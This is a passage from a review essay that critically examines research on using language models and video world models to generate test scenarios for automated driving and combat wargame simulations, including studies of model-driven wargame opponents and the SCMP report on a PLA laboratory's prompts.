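Cai and colleagues ran the 368 scenarios in the CARLA simulator with four driving systems and counted 533 violations: 205 broken traffic rules, 150 collisions and 178 timeouts. Some of these reveal real weaknesses in the driving systems. Apollo hit an unlit motorcycle at dusk, and Dora-RS, which relies on cameras alone, hit the opening door of a parked car. But the team attributes Apollo's many timeouts to the software linking it to CARLA, which sometimes lost the connection, so some of the violations came from the test setup. The team did not run a comparable set of hand-written or randomly sampled scenarios, so the study does not show whether generated scenarios expose more failures than older methods would for the same effort.

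### A retrained model with a correcting parser

Chen and colleagues come from a Beijing data company, a centre of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, an electric car maker and the simulation company Saimo. They call their generator Saimo Scenario.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights W unchanged and learns a correction, so that the model computes with

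W + BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices. Chen and colleagues use a rank of 8, meaning that B has eight columns and A has eight rows. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This lets a team fine-tune a model on modest hardware.

Chen and colleagues drew the 10,348 training examples from their own collection, which includes recorded drives, reconstructed accidents and scenarios from safety analysis, and used a language model to add paraphrases. The model learns from these examples to write scenarios in three layers, for the road, the entities on it and the environment. It uses short keywords instead of full sentences, which keeps the output within its length limit. The team argues that this also stops filler words from drawing the model's attention away from speeds and triggers.

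In one example, the user describes driving on a snowy city road when the truck ahead suddenly forces a lane change to the right. The original DeepSeek-7B replies with safety advice for the driver, which a simulator can't use. The fine-tuned model returns a structured description with snow, a car in the middle lane and a truck ahead that changes lane to the right.

It also adds an 80 km/h limit, an intersection and a no-U-turn sign, none of which the user mentioned. The truck seems to start in the right-hand lane, although a likely misprint makes this uncertain. If so, the truck moves away from the car, and there is no conflict to test.

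The parser that turns this text into an OpenSCENARIO 2.0 file also corrects it. If a vehicle travels at 200 km/h on a road with a limit of 120 km/h, the parser lowers its speed to the limit. If a vehicle faces the wrong way on a one-way road, the parser turns it around. Chen and colleagues say that such rules markedly reduce hallucination, but they don't report how often errors occurred with and without the rules.

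A more serious problem with these corrections is that the user, not the model, specified the forbidden behaviour in both examples. Real drivers speed and enter one-way streets from the wrong end, and a tester may well want to know how an automated car responds to them. By treating an illegal act as a mistake, the parser removes hazards the tester may have intended as well as the model's hallucinations. It would be safer to correct only values that the model added and to ask the tester about the others.

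This may be one reason to doubt the claim early in the paper that the model can produce rare scenarios on request. Chen and colleagues write in their conclusion that the model cannot yet generate extreme scenarios, which they attribute to the limited size and range of their training data.

Chen and colleagues' three fine-tuned models all scored above 99.7 out of 100 on BLEU and ROUGE, measures from translation and summarisation that compare short word sequences in the output with a reference text. The team therefore chose the fastest model, DeepSeek-7B, which took 0.53 seconds per answer. But swapping "left" for "right" once would barely change either score, although it would produce a different test. The scores may also be inflated if paraphrases of the same scenario appeared in both the training and validation data, and the team does not explain how they prevented this. They also do not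 report what share of the generated files ran.

Saimo's own simulation engineers scored the logic of the scenarios out of ten. The paper's text mentions nine engineers, but its table lists ten, with scores between 8 and 10. Another 18 Saimo engineers, in three groups, rated the tool's efficiency and the usefulness of its files. The paper calls this third-party evaluation, but one of its authors works at Saimo and the model is named after the company. The ratings suggest that the intended users like the tool. A stronger claim would require an independent team to compare its files with hand-written ones without knowing which were which.

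Estimates of the time saved depend heavily on the human baseline. Chen and colleagues say their model cuts two hours of work to a little over ten seconds, which implies a speed-up of several hundred times. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, the engineers needed just over ten minutes on average and GPT-4 about 55 seconds, a speed-up of about eleven times. Neither team reports how long an engineer then spends checking and adjusting a generated file, which could easily take longer than generating it.

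### The Jilin design and its testing tools

Zhu and colleagues have the language model write as few numbers as possible. Their knowledge base contains testing theory, standards, descriptions of the systems under test and simulator manuals. For each request, a program finds the relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model was also tuned with P-Tuning v2, which trains extra input vectors at each layer without changing the original weights.

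The model then selects the parameters the scenario needs and their ranges, and calls a tool to choose the values. One tool tries every combination, while others use combinatorial testing or random sampling. Another runs a genetic algorithm to search for scenarios in which the system nearly fails.

In the main experiment, the team asked for scenarios to test an automatic emergency braking system that measures distance with lidar. The model retrieved four standard tests, which involved a stationary car ahead, a slow car, a braking car and a pedestrian. It dropped the pedestrian test because the platform could simulate only two vehicles on a straight road. The platform could not simulate the pedestrian behind the bus either. Openly omitting a pedestrian is at least better than producing a file that is wrongly described as including one.

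For the stationary car, the combinatorial tool returned 13 scenarios, which Zhu and colleagues describe as having a coverage of 1. Each value of each parameter appears at least once, but the scenarios do not cover every pair of values. Pairing each of the 13 speeds with each of the nine distances would take at least 117 scenarios. The tests could therefore miss a fault that appears only at high speed and short range.

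One of the 13 scenarios places the stationary car 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 80 km/h in heavy rain. Even at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the moving car would need 31 metres to stop. Braking cannot prevent this collision, so a pass-or-fail score would unfairly penalise the system. The scenario can test only how much the system reduces the impact speed.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the generation task 100 times with their full system and with plain ChatGLM3-6B, which received a description of the simulator. One set of runs had to cover the parameter values, and the other had to find 100 critical scenarios. They give a success rate for each stage, and the percentages match whole numbers of runs only if each one refers to the runs that survived the stage before. On that reading, the counts are:

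| Runs out of 100 | Full system, coverage | Full system, critical | Plain model, coverage | Plain model, critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the relevant knowledge | 96 | 96 | – | – |
| Chose usable parameters | 90 | 90 | 86 | 86 |
| Produced the scenarios | 85 | 74 | 67 | 13 |
| Met the coverage requirement | 85 | – | 5 | – |

The plain model could name sensible parameters but could not work out a set of values that covered them. Simulation confirmed only 11.2% of the scenarios it proposed as critical, compared with 100% for the full system. Zhu and colleagues add that it sometimes replaced part of the list with an ellipsis.

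The comparison clearly favours tools over unaided text generation, but it is weaker evidence of the language model's value. The tools meet the requirement whenever they run properly, so the experiment mainly measures whether the model can start them with sensible settings, which an engineer could enter directly. To show that the model saves work, the team would have to time engineers doing the same task with and without it.

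They also had the system test two braking algorithms, evaluate the results and write reports. Its reports were accurate in 80% of cases for one algorithm and 82% for the other. The model sometimes wrote reports without using the measured data, and the team screened these out. Such hallucinations are particularly dangerous because an invented report can look like any other, whereas a faulty scenario file often crashes. A weakness of their separate test of the model's knowledge is that GPT-3.5 supplied half of the grade although it was also one of the competing models.

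### Scenarios for trajectory prediction

A driving system also has to predict where other road users will go, and developers need many examples of interacting vehicles to train it to do so. *ChatGPT-Based Scenario Engineer* (2024) presents SeGPT, a generator of such examples that draws on scenarios engineering and Wang's work on parallel driving. According to Gao and colleagues, SeGPT uses GPT-4 to create new test data from recorded trajectories in the INTERACTION dataset. They report comparing a plain request with one that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

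Its abstract claims that the scenarios are varied and could improve prediction algorithms, but it gives no numbers. Variety alone is weak evidence that the scenarios are useful, because impossible trajectories can also be varied. A more convincing test would be to train one prediction model with the generated data and another without it, then compare their errors on recorded traffic not used to train either model.

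The article appeared in the same journal as the retracted Sora letter by Li and colleagues, and whether IEEE has retracted it too is unconfirmed. IEEE's page for the article showed no retraction mark in March 2025, but several of the journal's known retractions came later.

*Trajectory-LLM* produces the same kind of data more directly. The tester briefly describes how vehicles interact on a map, and the model generates their trajectories from the text.

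### How generated files go wrong

Failures that stop the file from loading are the easiest to notice. In Text2Scenario they typically occur when the model picks a component outside the repository, for which the library has no code. The prompt allows this so that the model can suggest hazards nobody listed. A stricter prompt would make more files load, but it could hide errors. If the repository had no bus, a model limited to listed components might pick a car instead. The file would run, but the car would be too low to hide an adult pedestrian.

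Errors in road geometry arise when individually reasonable choices conflict with each other. Cai and colleagues give the example of an intersection whose lane marking permits lane changes, where traffic law would normally require a solid line. They use a fixed order of assembly to try to prevent such conflicts, and a person examines any that remain. Gao and colleagues' system, TTSG, instead chooses the road last, ranking the available roads by how well they suit the vehicles' behaviour.

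Missing actors are harder to detect because the file usually still runs. In one description used by Cai and colleagues, a vehicle cuts in from a lane of stationary traffic. The model sometimes generated that vehicle but left out the stationary traffic. The car under test then has a clear view of a vehicle that should have been partly hidden, so the test is easier than its description suggests. Leaving out the parked bus would have the same effect on the pedestrian scenario.

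Scenarios can also leave out physical conditions. The students gave low marks to one where a car should lose control on a wet road, because the simulation showed too little water and the file didn't specify the road's friction. If the simulator in the bus example showed rain but kept the grip of a dry road, a car braking at 8 m/s² would stop in about 13 metres instead of 18, and a system too slow for a wet road could pass the test.

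Cai and colleagues found that descriptions with the same meaning can lead to different scenarios, even after checking and voting. A tester who wants to repeat a test on a new software version should therefore keep the generated file as well as the description.

The base models in all three papers date from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models would probably fill in more fields correctly, but they would not fix a parser that slows down every speeding driver or a platform that has no pedestrians.

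Bad timing would also remain hard to see, because a file looks normal even when its trigger distance is 60 metres instead of 22. A quick check is to run each file once with a car that never brakes or steers away. If this car hits nobody, the scenario cannot show whether the system under test would have avoided a collision. The genetic search of Zhu and colleagues partly performs this check, since it keeps only scenarios in which the predicted time to collision falls below a threshold. Cai and colleagues had experts adjust the interactions by hand, and Chen and colleagues report no such check.

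## Combat simulation with generated scenarios and model-driven opponents

A combat simulation scenario (想定) is the file that sets the forces, terrain, missions and events for a military simulation run. It serves the same purpose as an OpenSCENARIO file in driving simulation, but its author usually starts from an operational document that is written for people and describes many units with interdependent tasks. A language model could convert that document into a scenario file. It could also command the opposing force during the simulation, so that the enemy responds to the system under test instead of following a script.

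The public evidence for conversion is mostly claims without figures. Work on model-driven opponents is easier to judge because several teams have published win rates or test scores.

### From an operational document to a scenario file

Complaints about the cost of these files predate large language models. Zeng, Gong and Li (2021), in *Combat system-of-systems simulation scenario generation approach based on semantic matching*, call traditional scenario modelling slow and expensive. They collected weapon parameters from the web into a knowledge base, then matched terms in a conceptual model of an operation to simulation scenario fields with similar meanings. This method moves data from one structured description to another, so somebody still has to write the conceptual model.

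*A Review of Intelligent Generation of Combat Simulation Scenarios* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) discusses how language models might address the shortcomings of the mainstream methods. In other papers, the same group identifies two of these shortcomings: scenarios take too long to write, and finished ones are hard to reuse. Poor reuse means that a test centre may have to start again whenever it receives a new vehicle.

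*An Automated Generation Method for Combat Simulation Scenarios* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's own method for army tactical scenarios in six steps. Suppose the document reads: "At 0600 a tank company crosses the north bridge and seizes Hill 40. A mortar platoon supports it from the wood. One enemy infantry platoon holds the hill."

1. The language model calls a semantic segmentation algorithm, which splits the document by meaning, and rearranges the pieces into modules. One module might hold the forces, another the terrain and another the timetable.
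2. Several agents, each driven by the language model, extract the simulation elements from their own modules. They work together through a "model contextual protocol", presumably the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data.
3. The elements form a knowledge graph, a network in which the nodes are things and the links are relations. Here "tank company" would have a link to "north bridge" labelled "crosses".
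4. A dense retrieval algorithm uses the graph to match the scenario data to ready-made templates for segments of the file.
5. The system generates the segments in parallel.
6. The language model joins them into a complete scenario.

Dense retrieval turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common measure of the match between a scenario element with vector q and a template with vector t is

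s(q, t) = (q · t) / (‖q‖ ‖t‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The system would pick the template with the highest score. This can go wrong when a military word has several senses. The mortar platoon "supports" the tanks by firing, but a supply column also "supports" them, and a template for resupply might score well. The resulting file would probably load, with a mortar platoon that never fires.

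Templates, like the repository in Text2Scenario, limit how much syntax the model has to produce. Parallel generation saves time but can make segments inconsistent. For example, the mortars might open fire at 0630 because the agent that processed their module did not receive the time of the crossing. A shared knowledge graph should help if both segments take their times from it. Errors are harder to prevent in the last step, because the language model processes the whole file again and could introduce new ones while joining the parts.

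Dong and his co-authors claim significant advantages over baseline methods in speed and the accuracy of scenario elements. Their abstract describes the evidence only as "a specific test set" and gives neither its size nor any results. As with the fields in Text2Scenario, few scenarios could be entirely correct even if the average accuracy for elements is high.

Conversion is easier to check than the expansion of a single sentence used in some driving systems, because an operational document states much of what the file should contain. An officer can list those elements before seeing the output, then check the file against the list. The document may still omit details such as ammunition and the quality of radio contact, and the values a model fills in could determine the outcome of the battle without anyone noticing.

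The group has also built a system for equipment combat simulation, described by Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) in *Design and Implementation of Scenario Generation Based on Large Language Model*. Users can either draw on stored scenarios through retrieval-augmented generation or convert operational text. The authors, from the Army Academy of Armored Forces in Beijing, two numbered units and the Army Staff, report that practical applications improved efficiency and reuse. That would go beyond a proposal, but the abstract gives no figures and does not identify the users. Dong and Hu co-wrote all three papers, so the papers count as one line of work and cannot confirm each other.

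The boldest claim about speed comes from a press item, GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025). It relays an announcement from Xi'an Technological University that a commander needs 48 hours to arrange a scenario that AI can reconstruct in 10,000 versions in 48 seconds. The item describes no test. At over 200 versions a second, the system is probably varying the parameters of one scenario, which is useful but much easier than writing 10,000 separate ones.

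### Opponents that react

A scripted enemy, like recorded traffic, does not react to what the other side does. If a tank company crosses a different bridge from the one the script assumes, the script still sends the enemy's reserve to the original bridge. A closed-loop test needs an opponent that responds to such changes.

Chinese researchers mostly develop model-driven opponents in computer wargames, where two sides move units across a map and fight under fixed rules. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) write in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* that these differ from games such as Go in that the sides are unequal, chance plays a more realistic part, and decisions carry high risk. Programmers can write rules for an opponent or train one by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards over many games. Writing rules takes expert labour, and the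 rules transfer badly to new situations. Training can be unstable and needs a lot of computing power.

*Self Generated Wargame AI* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), from Nanjing University, was an early attempt to use a language model instead. GPT-4 planned for a whole side, and GPT-3.5 generated replies for the individual pieces, which could include objections to their orders. GPT-4 revised the plan until there were no more objections. The program chose which past events to include in a prompt by scoring each memory with a weighted sum of its recency, importance and relevance. The language model rated importance and relevance from 1 to 10.

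Six red pieces fought five blue ones for a flag in the middle of the map. A side won by reaching the flag first or by destroying the other side. Sun and his co-authors conclude that the language model is significantly stronger than reinforcement learning, but their scores are more mixed than that:

| Player | Kill | Reach the goal | Survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with an expert's document | 298 | 10,504 | 4,238 |
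| Language model alone | 332 | 9,106 | 5,102 |
| Best reinforcement learner at reaching the goal | 745 | 9,102 | 4,985 |
| DQN, an older reinforcement learner | 1,285 | 6,948 | 5,154 |

Without the expert's document, the language model matched the best learner at reaching the goal. With or without the document, it scored far lower on kills than any of the four learners. If higher scores are better throughout, the document led the model to pursue the flag at the expense of everything else. Reaching the flag wins under these rules, but it would rarely end a real battle. The paper shows win rates only in charts, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old.

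### The Institute of Automation's games

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), from the Institute of Automation and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used a much larger game in *Decision Technology Based on Large Language Model for Wargame*. Their language model first gives broad tasks to teams of units, then breaks each task down for the individual units. Teams exchange messages, and the agent keeps a memory of earlier play. After a game, it records what went wrong and uses those notes in the next one, without retraining the model.

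The team played the agent against three existing programs, DemoAgent, ZdzjAgent and Alphawar, on a fixed map. They also removed two parts of the agent in turn and ran another program, RDAgent, against the same opponents.

| Player | Wins as red | Wins as blue | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 71.3% | 90.7% | 81.0% |
| Without memory | 68.0% | 88.0% | 78.0% |
| Without coordination between teams | 64.0% | 84.7% | 74.4% |
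| RDAgent | 56.0% | 70.0% | 63.0% |

The number of games has to be inferred. Every win rate against a single opponent is an even percentage, which is consistent with 50 games per opponent and side, or 300 in total. If so, the full agent won 243 games and RDAgent won 189, a difference too large to be due to chance. But memory added only nine wins, which could easily be luck.

DemoAgent, a weak player, also inflates the total. The full agent beat it in 90% of games as red and 98% as blue, but won 60% and 64% of its games as red against the other two opponents. Over 50 games, a 60% win rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%, so the agent may be no better than ZdzjAgent when playing red.

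Wang and colleagues also tested the agent on three other map scenarios, where it won 76.0%, 79.3% and 80.0% of its games. On each map, the four programs' win rates add up to about 200%, as they would if every program played the other three and no game was drawn. The agent came first on all three maps, which supports the claim that it adapts to new terrain. Alphawar came second on two maps and ZdzjAgent on the third.

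The replays show how the agent lost. In one game, red's vehicles charged ahead of the infantry and ran into an ambush. After several rounds of play and reflection, the vehicles stayed behind the infantry and red lost fewer of them. In a replay without coordination, one team had a single vehicle left to take an objective while two nearby teams did nothing to help. These are single games chosen as illustrations, but they are more useful to a tester than the win rates because they show what the system under test would face.

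### Combining language models with older methods

In *Large Language Models in Wargaming*, Chen and Chu (2024), of an aviation industry research centre, hoped that language models would help with unforeseen developments, to which earlier AI struggles to adapt. More recent proposals keep the earlier AI and put a language model on top of it.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Construction Approach of LLM-empowered Tactical Wargame Decision-making Agents*, consider four partners for the language model:

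- a behaviour tree, which arranges conditions and actions in branches
- a finite state machine, in which a unit is always in one state, such as advancing or defending, and changes state by fixed rules
- heuristic search, which looks several moves ahead and uses rules of thumb to discard poor options
- deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards

A language model might assign a platoon to delay the enemy at a bridge, while a behaviour tree handles the movement and firing. This division is useful to testers because the tree behaves the same way each time and engineers can inspect it, but it also limits the opponent to actions that somebody wrote into the tree. Liu and his co-authors present their framework as ideas and technical approaches, and they report no games in the abstract.

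Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Dynamic Task Planning for Wargaming Based on Large Language Models*, combine large and small models in a hierarchy. The system plans the whole battle, then evaluates and updates the plan over time. Before the system searches its memory, a language model rewrites the query to add missing context. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, they found "good task planning capability" and good instruction-following, but neither result measures how often the system wins.

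### What WGSR-Bench measured

The Institute of Automation has also tested language models on the separate skills that a wargame player needs. For *WGSR-Bench*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 1,208 questions from a database of more than 400,000 games recorded on the MiaoSuan wargame platform. They gave the questions to models and to about 150 people from professional colleges and universities, who ranged from beginners to national-level players and instructors in military strategy.

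| Skill | Questions | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the situation | 424 | Doubao-v1, 58.2 | 79.9 |
| Understanding the opponent | 420 | DeepSeek R1, 49.1 | 77.9 (general), 85.7 (professional) |
| Choosing a policy | 364 | GPT-4.1, 60.0 | 45.0 (average), 80.7 (expert), 92.3 (elite) |

In the first test, the models did worst on questions that required an overall judgement of the battle. People scored 85.9 on these and the best model scored 37.5. All four models' scores are multiples of 1/24, so there may have been only 24 such questions. If so, the best model got nine right and the runner-up seven. The gap between people and models is still large, but the ranking of the models is unreliable.

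In one part of the test on opponents, Yin and colleagues told the model what kind of commander it faced, such as one who avoids risk, and asked it to choose that commander's most likely next action. DeepSeek R1 scored 21.9 for cautious commanders and 31.1 for bold ones, compared with 83.8 and 86.3 for professional players. It did better, at 60.6, for commanders who pursue long-term rewards. A tester who writes "play a cautious enemy" in a prompt may therefore get an enemy that behaves differently. Choosing an answer from a list differs from commanding a force, but a model that cannot recognise cautious play is unlikely to produce it reliably.

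The third test appears more favourable to the models, since three of the four beat the average players, but it was graded differently. Some tasks asked for free-form plans, which a language model, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, scored for qualities including clarity and completeness. People who knew the right move but explained it in one line may have lost points to models that write at length. Qwen 2.5 VL was also one of the four models tested. It came third, so there is no obvious bias in its favour, but only a second evaluator could rule that out.

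Yin and colleagues used a model from the company Zhipu as a player. The model chose the strategy, and conventional rules carried out the plan. Over 16 scenarios, its average win rate against the platform's demonstration programs was 63% as red and 19% as blue. In six scenarios it never won as blue. In one of these it also won every game as red, so the red side won regardless of who played it, and the result reflects the scenario more than the players. The win rates are consistent with ten games per side in each scenario, which would be too few to distinguish most of the scenarios from each other.

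Wang's agent, from the same institute, easily beat its own demonstration opponent. The comparison is imperfect because the scenarios differ and the demonstration programs may too, but it suggests that the software around the model and the choice of scenario can matter as much as the model. The scores are also for models from early 2025 or before. Current models would probably do better, but these results don't show whether they would understand a cautious commander.

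### A strong player and a realistic enemy

Win rates measure strength. Whether a tester needs a strong opponent depends on the purpose of the test. To find weaknesses, the strongest available player is a sensible choice, because it will exploit faults that a careless one would miss. To estimate how equipment would perform in use, the tester needs opponents in realistic proportions. If enemies of type k turn up with probability w_k, and the system succeeds against them with probability p_k, its overall success rate is

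P = Σₖ w_k p_k.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone survives 90% of runs against an enemy that stays in its positions and 40% against one that hunts it. If 80% of real enemies stay put, the drone's survival rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. A stronger player might learn that hunting works and do it every time, which would lower the test result to 40%, while a weak player that never learned to hunt would raise it to 90%.

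A player can also be strong in a game because of the game's own rules, as with the flag in the Nanjing study. A real commander has to worry about what happens after taking the hill, and about late orders and tired troops. If the simulator leaves these out, a player that improves in it only gets better at fighting without them. Reflection doesn't solve this. Wang's vehicles learned to stay behind the infantry, which looks like sound tactics, but they learned it against other programs and could as easily have learned those programs' quirks.

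In *基于预训练大模型的行动方案生成方法*, a study of action plans from pre-trained models led from the National University of Defense Technology, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that different models gave plans of different styles for the same task, and warned that this could affect the outcome. If a test centre upgrades its language model between two trials, it also changes the simulated opponent, so any improvement in the second version of a vehicle may come entirely from that change. The centre should keep the old model for comparisons, and use several models to measure how much the result depends on the opponent.

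A common design for wargame systems might make such substitutions easier. The China Institute of Command and Control (CICC) has issued a group standard, *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025), which sets out an overall architecture and took effect on 27 November 2025.

Researchers could use the MiaoSuan recordings, which contain many games between people, to measure how realistic a model-driven opponent is. They could show experienced officers a mixture of human and machine games and ask which is which. They could also compare how often human and machine players retreat, wait or accept heavy losses. Human players are an imperfect standard because they may take risks at a computer that they would avoid in battle, but these comparisons would at least reveal an opponent that behaves like no human player.

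### The dispute over three prompts

Another possible check is to ask a model about a battle whose course is already known. Sun Yifeng and other researchers at a People's Liberation Army information engineering university tried something like this in a December 2023 paper. They proposed an agent that would learn in simulation to predict how a battle develops, and used commercial language models in place of parts of the agent.

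Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024), a critique in a newsletter about China, reproduces what the paper shows of the trial, which consisted of three prompts. In the first, the researchers described to Baidu's Ernie the Libyan and American forces in a 1986 confrontation and asked how the Americans would attack. They then asked how Libya should respond. In the third, they gave iFlytek's Spark a map from the 1991 Gulf War and asked for the next moves of several formations.

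On 12 January 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese military laboratory had created a "physical link" between its AI and the two commercial models. The newspaper said that the military AI turned sensor data and reports from the front into descriptions, passed them to the models and wrote further prompts with no human involvement, and that the models correctly predicted the next American move. It later changed the article to say that the laboratory had "tested" its system on the models, removing the claim of a physical link.

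Pekingnology replies that the paper describes no working military AI, so there was nothing to link. The researchers called their work a preliminary idea and attempt. Pekingnology adds that the map was identical to ones in public sources, and that the newspaper mistook a phrase about the goal, fully automatic deduction, for a description of the trial. This is convincing about what the paper shows, and the long quotations in Chinese let readers check the translation. But Pekingnology goes further than this evidence allows when it says that no military AI existed at all, because the researchers may have a system that the paper does not describe.

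As the critique also points out, the experiment's main flaw is that Ernie may have read about the well-documented 1986 attack during training. A correct answer could therefore be memory rather than prediction. The researchers also told Ernie to assume that the Americans would first destroy the air defences and then strike the main targets in force, and they listed those targets. According to the critique, the real attack had the same two phases, so Ernie could match history on this point by repeating its instructions.

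The researchers were less impressed than the newspaper. They found Ernie's predictions too general to explore the different ways a battle might go, and thought the map made Spark's answer more specific. But they set no criteria for a good prediction, and they published only part of the first prompt, so nobody else can repeat the trial exactly.

A better experiment would use an exercise that could not be in any model's training data and leave the plan of attack out of the prompt. Officers would write down beforehand what counts as a correct prediction, and some of them would make their own predictions from the same information. A simpler version could keep the 1986 battle but change the names and move the air defences, to check whether the model still describes the historical attack and is therefore reproducing it from training data.

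## Generating virtual environments with video and world models

A car that steers by its cameras has to be tested with images. For a pedestrian hidden behind a parked bus, the scenario file gives only everyone's position and the moment she starts to walk. Another program must generate what each camera would record, frame by frame. Game engines have done this for years, and since 2023 Chinese laboratories and carmakers have trained video generators to do it too.

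### From noise to camera images

The generators learn by repairing damaged recordings. During training, a program mixes a real video x₀ with random noise ε. *X-World 1.6* (2026), a technical report from the car maker XPeng, uses the mixture

x = (1 − σ)x₀ + σε,

where σ runs from 0 for a clean video to 1 for pure noise. The model receives x and learns to predict v = ε − x₀. If it predicts v correctly, x − σv is the original video. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and σ is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.2 and v is −1.2, so x − σv is 0.2 + 0.6, which gives 0.8 again.

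To generate a new video, the program starts with pure noise (σ = 1). The model cannot predict v correctly at this point because countless streets would fit, so its first prediction is roughly an average of them, which looks like a blur. The program therefore removes only part of the noise and runs the model again on the slightly clearer result. The slow version of the generator in *ZYT-World* (2026) takes 40 such steps. Both systems work on compressed video, and a decoder produces the images at the end.

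Extra inputs, called conditions, determine which street appears. *DriveArena* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a simulator project led by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, draws the lane lines and a 3D box for each object onto every camera's view. The model also receives a text description, the camera settings and a reference image that sets the style of the street. For the bus scenario, a tester would place a large box at the right-hand edge of the road and a small one behind it, and add the text "medium rain, daytime".

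A car has several cameras with overlapping views, and a bus that leaves the front view must look like the same bus when it enters the side view. The generators use cross-view attention for this, which lets each part of one camera's image draw on the images from other cameras. ZYT-World limits this attention to cameras that can see the same area. The generators also use attention to earlier frames to keep the bus consistent over time, so that it does not change colour.

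DriveArena, ZYT-World and X-World 1.6 produce only camera images, so they could not supply the input for the lidar-based braking system that Zhu and colleagues tested at Jilin.

### Clips and closed loops

A finished video clip can test whether a car's software detects the pedestrian, but not whether the car stops in time. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of a driving benchmark, points out that all tests on recorded data have this limitation, because the driving model's actions don't affect what happens next.

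DriveArena runs a closed-loop simulation with two programs. A traffic simulator moves the other vehicles by explicit rules, and an image generator draws the scene. Every half second of simulated time, the driving system receives new images and plans a path. The traffic simulator then moves the car along that path, lets the other vehicles react, and passes the new layout to the image generator.

This division makes scoring easier, since the traffic simulator has exact positions and can detect a collision without analysing any images. But it also means that if the generator fails to draw the pedestrian, the car drives through the place where she should be and the simulator records a collision, so the system under test fails because of the generator's mistake.

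In a closed loop, the generator also has to continue from its own output. *HorizonDrive* (2026), from Wuhan University, the driving-technology company Horizon Robotics and others, writes one step as

ẑ(T+1 … T+K) ~ p(z(T+1 … T+K) | z(1 … T), c(T+1 … T+K)).

The model takes the last T frames z and the driving commands c for the next K frames, generates those K frames and adds them to its history. After a few steps the history contains only generated frames, and any flaws in them affect later frames.

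In a simple model of error accumulation, each step multiplies the existing error by a factor a and adds one new unit, so the error after n steps is (aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1). With a = 1.1, the error reaches about 57 units after 20 steps, but with a = 0.9 it never exceeds 10. Real errors, such as bent lane lines or a car losing its shape, don't reduce to one number, but developers similarly try to make the model correct old errors faster than it adds new ones.

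Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to recover from its own mistakes, because the model always continues from clean recordings. HorizonDrive first has the model continue from its own output, then trains it to return from this flawed history to what really happened next. XPeng's team also trains on generated history, and uses the error in later frames to adjust how the model generates earlier ones.

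A separate problem is that parts of a scene can change while they are out of view. ZYT-World keeps only the opening and most recent frames of a run, so the basic model generates a street anew if the car returns after that street has dropped out of the history. The team added a memory that supplies evidence from an earlier drive through the same place. *X-World 1.6* lists a related limit, that the model may not restore what was there before a long occlusion. A stop sign hidden by a passing lorry could reappear as a different sign, which would make the car's response hard to judge.

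### What the Sora proposals expected

In early 2024, members of Fei-Yue Wang's circle hoped that a general video generator would supply much of the virtual environment. In *Sora for Intelligent Vehicles*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid having to plan agents and customise scenarios by hand. They anticipated "artificiofactual experiments", which seems to mean experiments that combine artificial and real elements.

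*Sora-Based Parallel Vision for Smart Sensing of Intelligent Vehicles* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses perception. Existing models recognise known objects in familiar kinds of scene but struggle in unseen ones, and the letter describes a path from "basic" through "enhanced" to "generalized" intelligence. *Sora for hierarchical parallel motion planner* (Teng, Yan and colleagues, 2024) proposes using Sora to generate events unlike anything in a planner's training data, for the planner to consider in its decisions.

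Wang co-wrote all three articles. They appeared in the journal that published the retracted Sora letter, but they are not among the five retractions described earlier. Their abstracts describe prospects and possible uses, and none reports results from a driving system running on Sora's output. A text prompt is also a poor way to specify a test, because a tester can use it to request a pedestrian behind a bus but can't reliably place her 2.8 metres from the centre of the car's path.

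In *Prospective Role of Foundation Models in Advancing Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2024 review led from Tongji University, Wu, Gao and colleagues expected more from world models, which could generate unseen but plausible driving environments. By then, other Chinese teams had built generators with geometric controls.

### DriveArena and its predecessors

*DriveDreamer* (2023) described its approach as a shift from modelling games and simulated environments to modelling real driving. *MagicDrive* (2023) added control over the positions of objects across several cameras, but its night scenes were too bright and it could not generate weather absent from its training data. This seriously limits its use in testing, because testers want generators largely to supply rare conditions missing from their recordings. The survey *World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) credits Drive-WM as the first multi-camera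 world model for end-to-end driving.

Much of this work used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes. According to *World Models* (2026), another survey, the dataset contains only 5.5 hours of driving. DriveArena trained on 700 of the scenes.

To check DriveArena's images, Yang and colleagues generated replacements for the recordings in another 150 nuScenes scenes. They gave both versions to UniAD, a system that plans a path from camera images.

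| Images | Object detection score | Average path error | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 49.85 | 1.05 m | 0.910 |
| Generated by DriveArena | 30.03 | 1.18 m | 0.902 |
| Generated by MagicDrive | 28.36 | 1.22 m | – |

The driving score combines penalties for collisions and for leaving the road with an average of progress, time to collision and comfort. It fell by less than 1% on the generated images, which Yang and colleagues attribute partly to the images' realism, but UniAD's object detection score fell by 40%. Their other explanation, that UniAD relies heavily on information about its own motion, fits both results better, because a planner that mostly continues its current motion will score well even if the images are poor.

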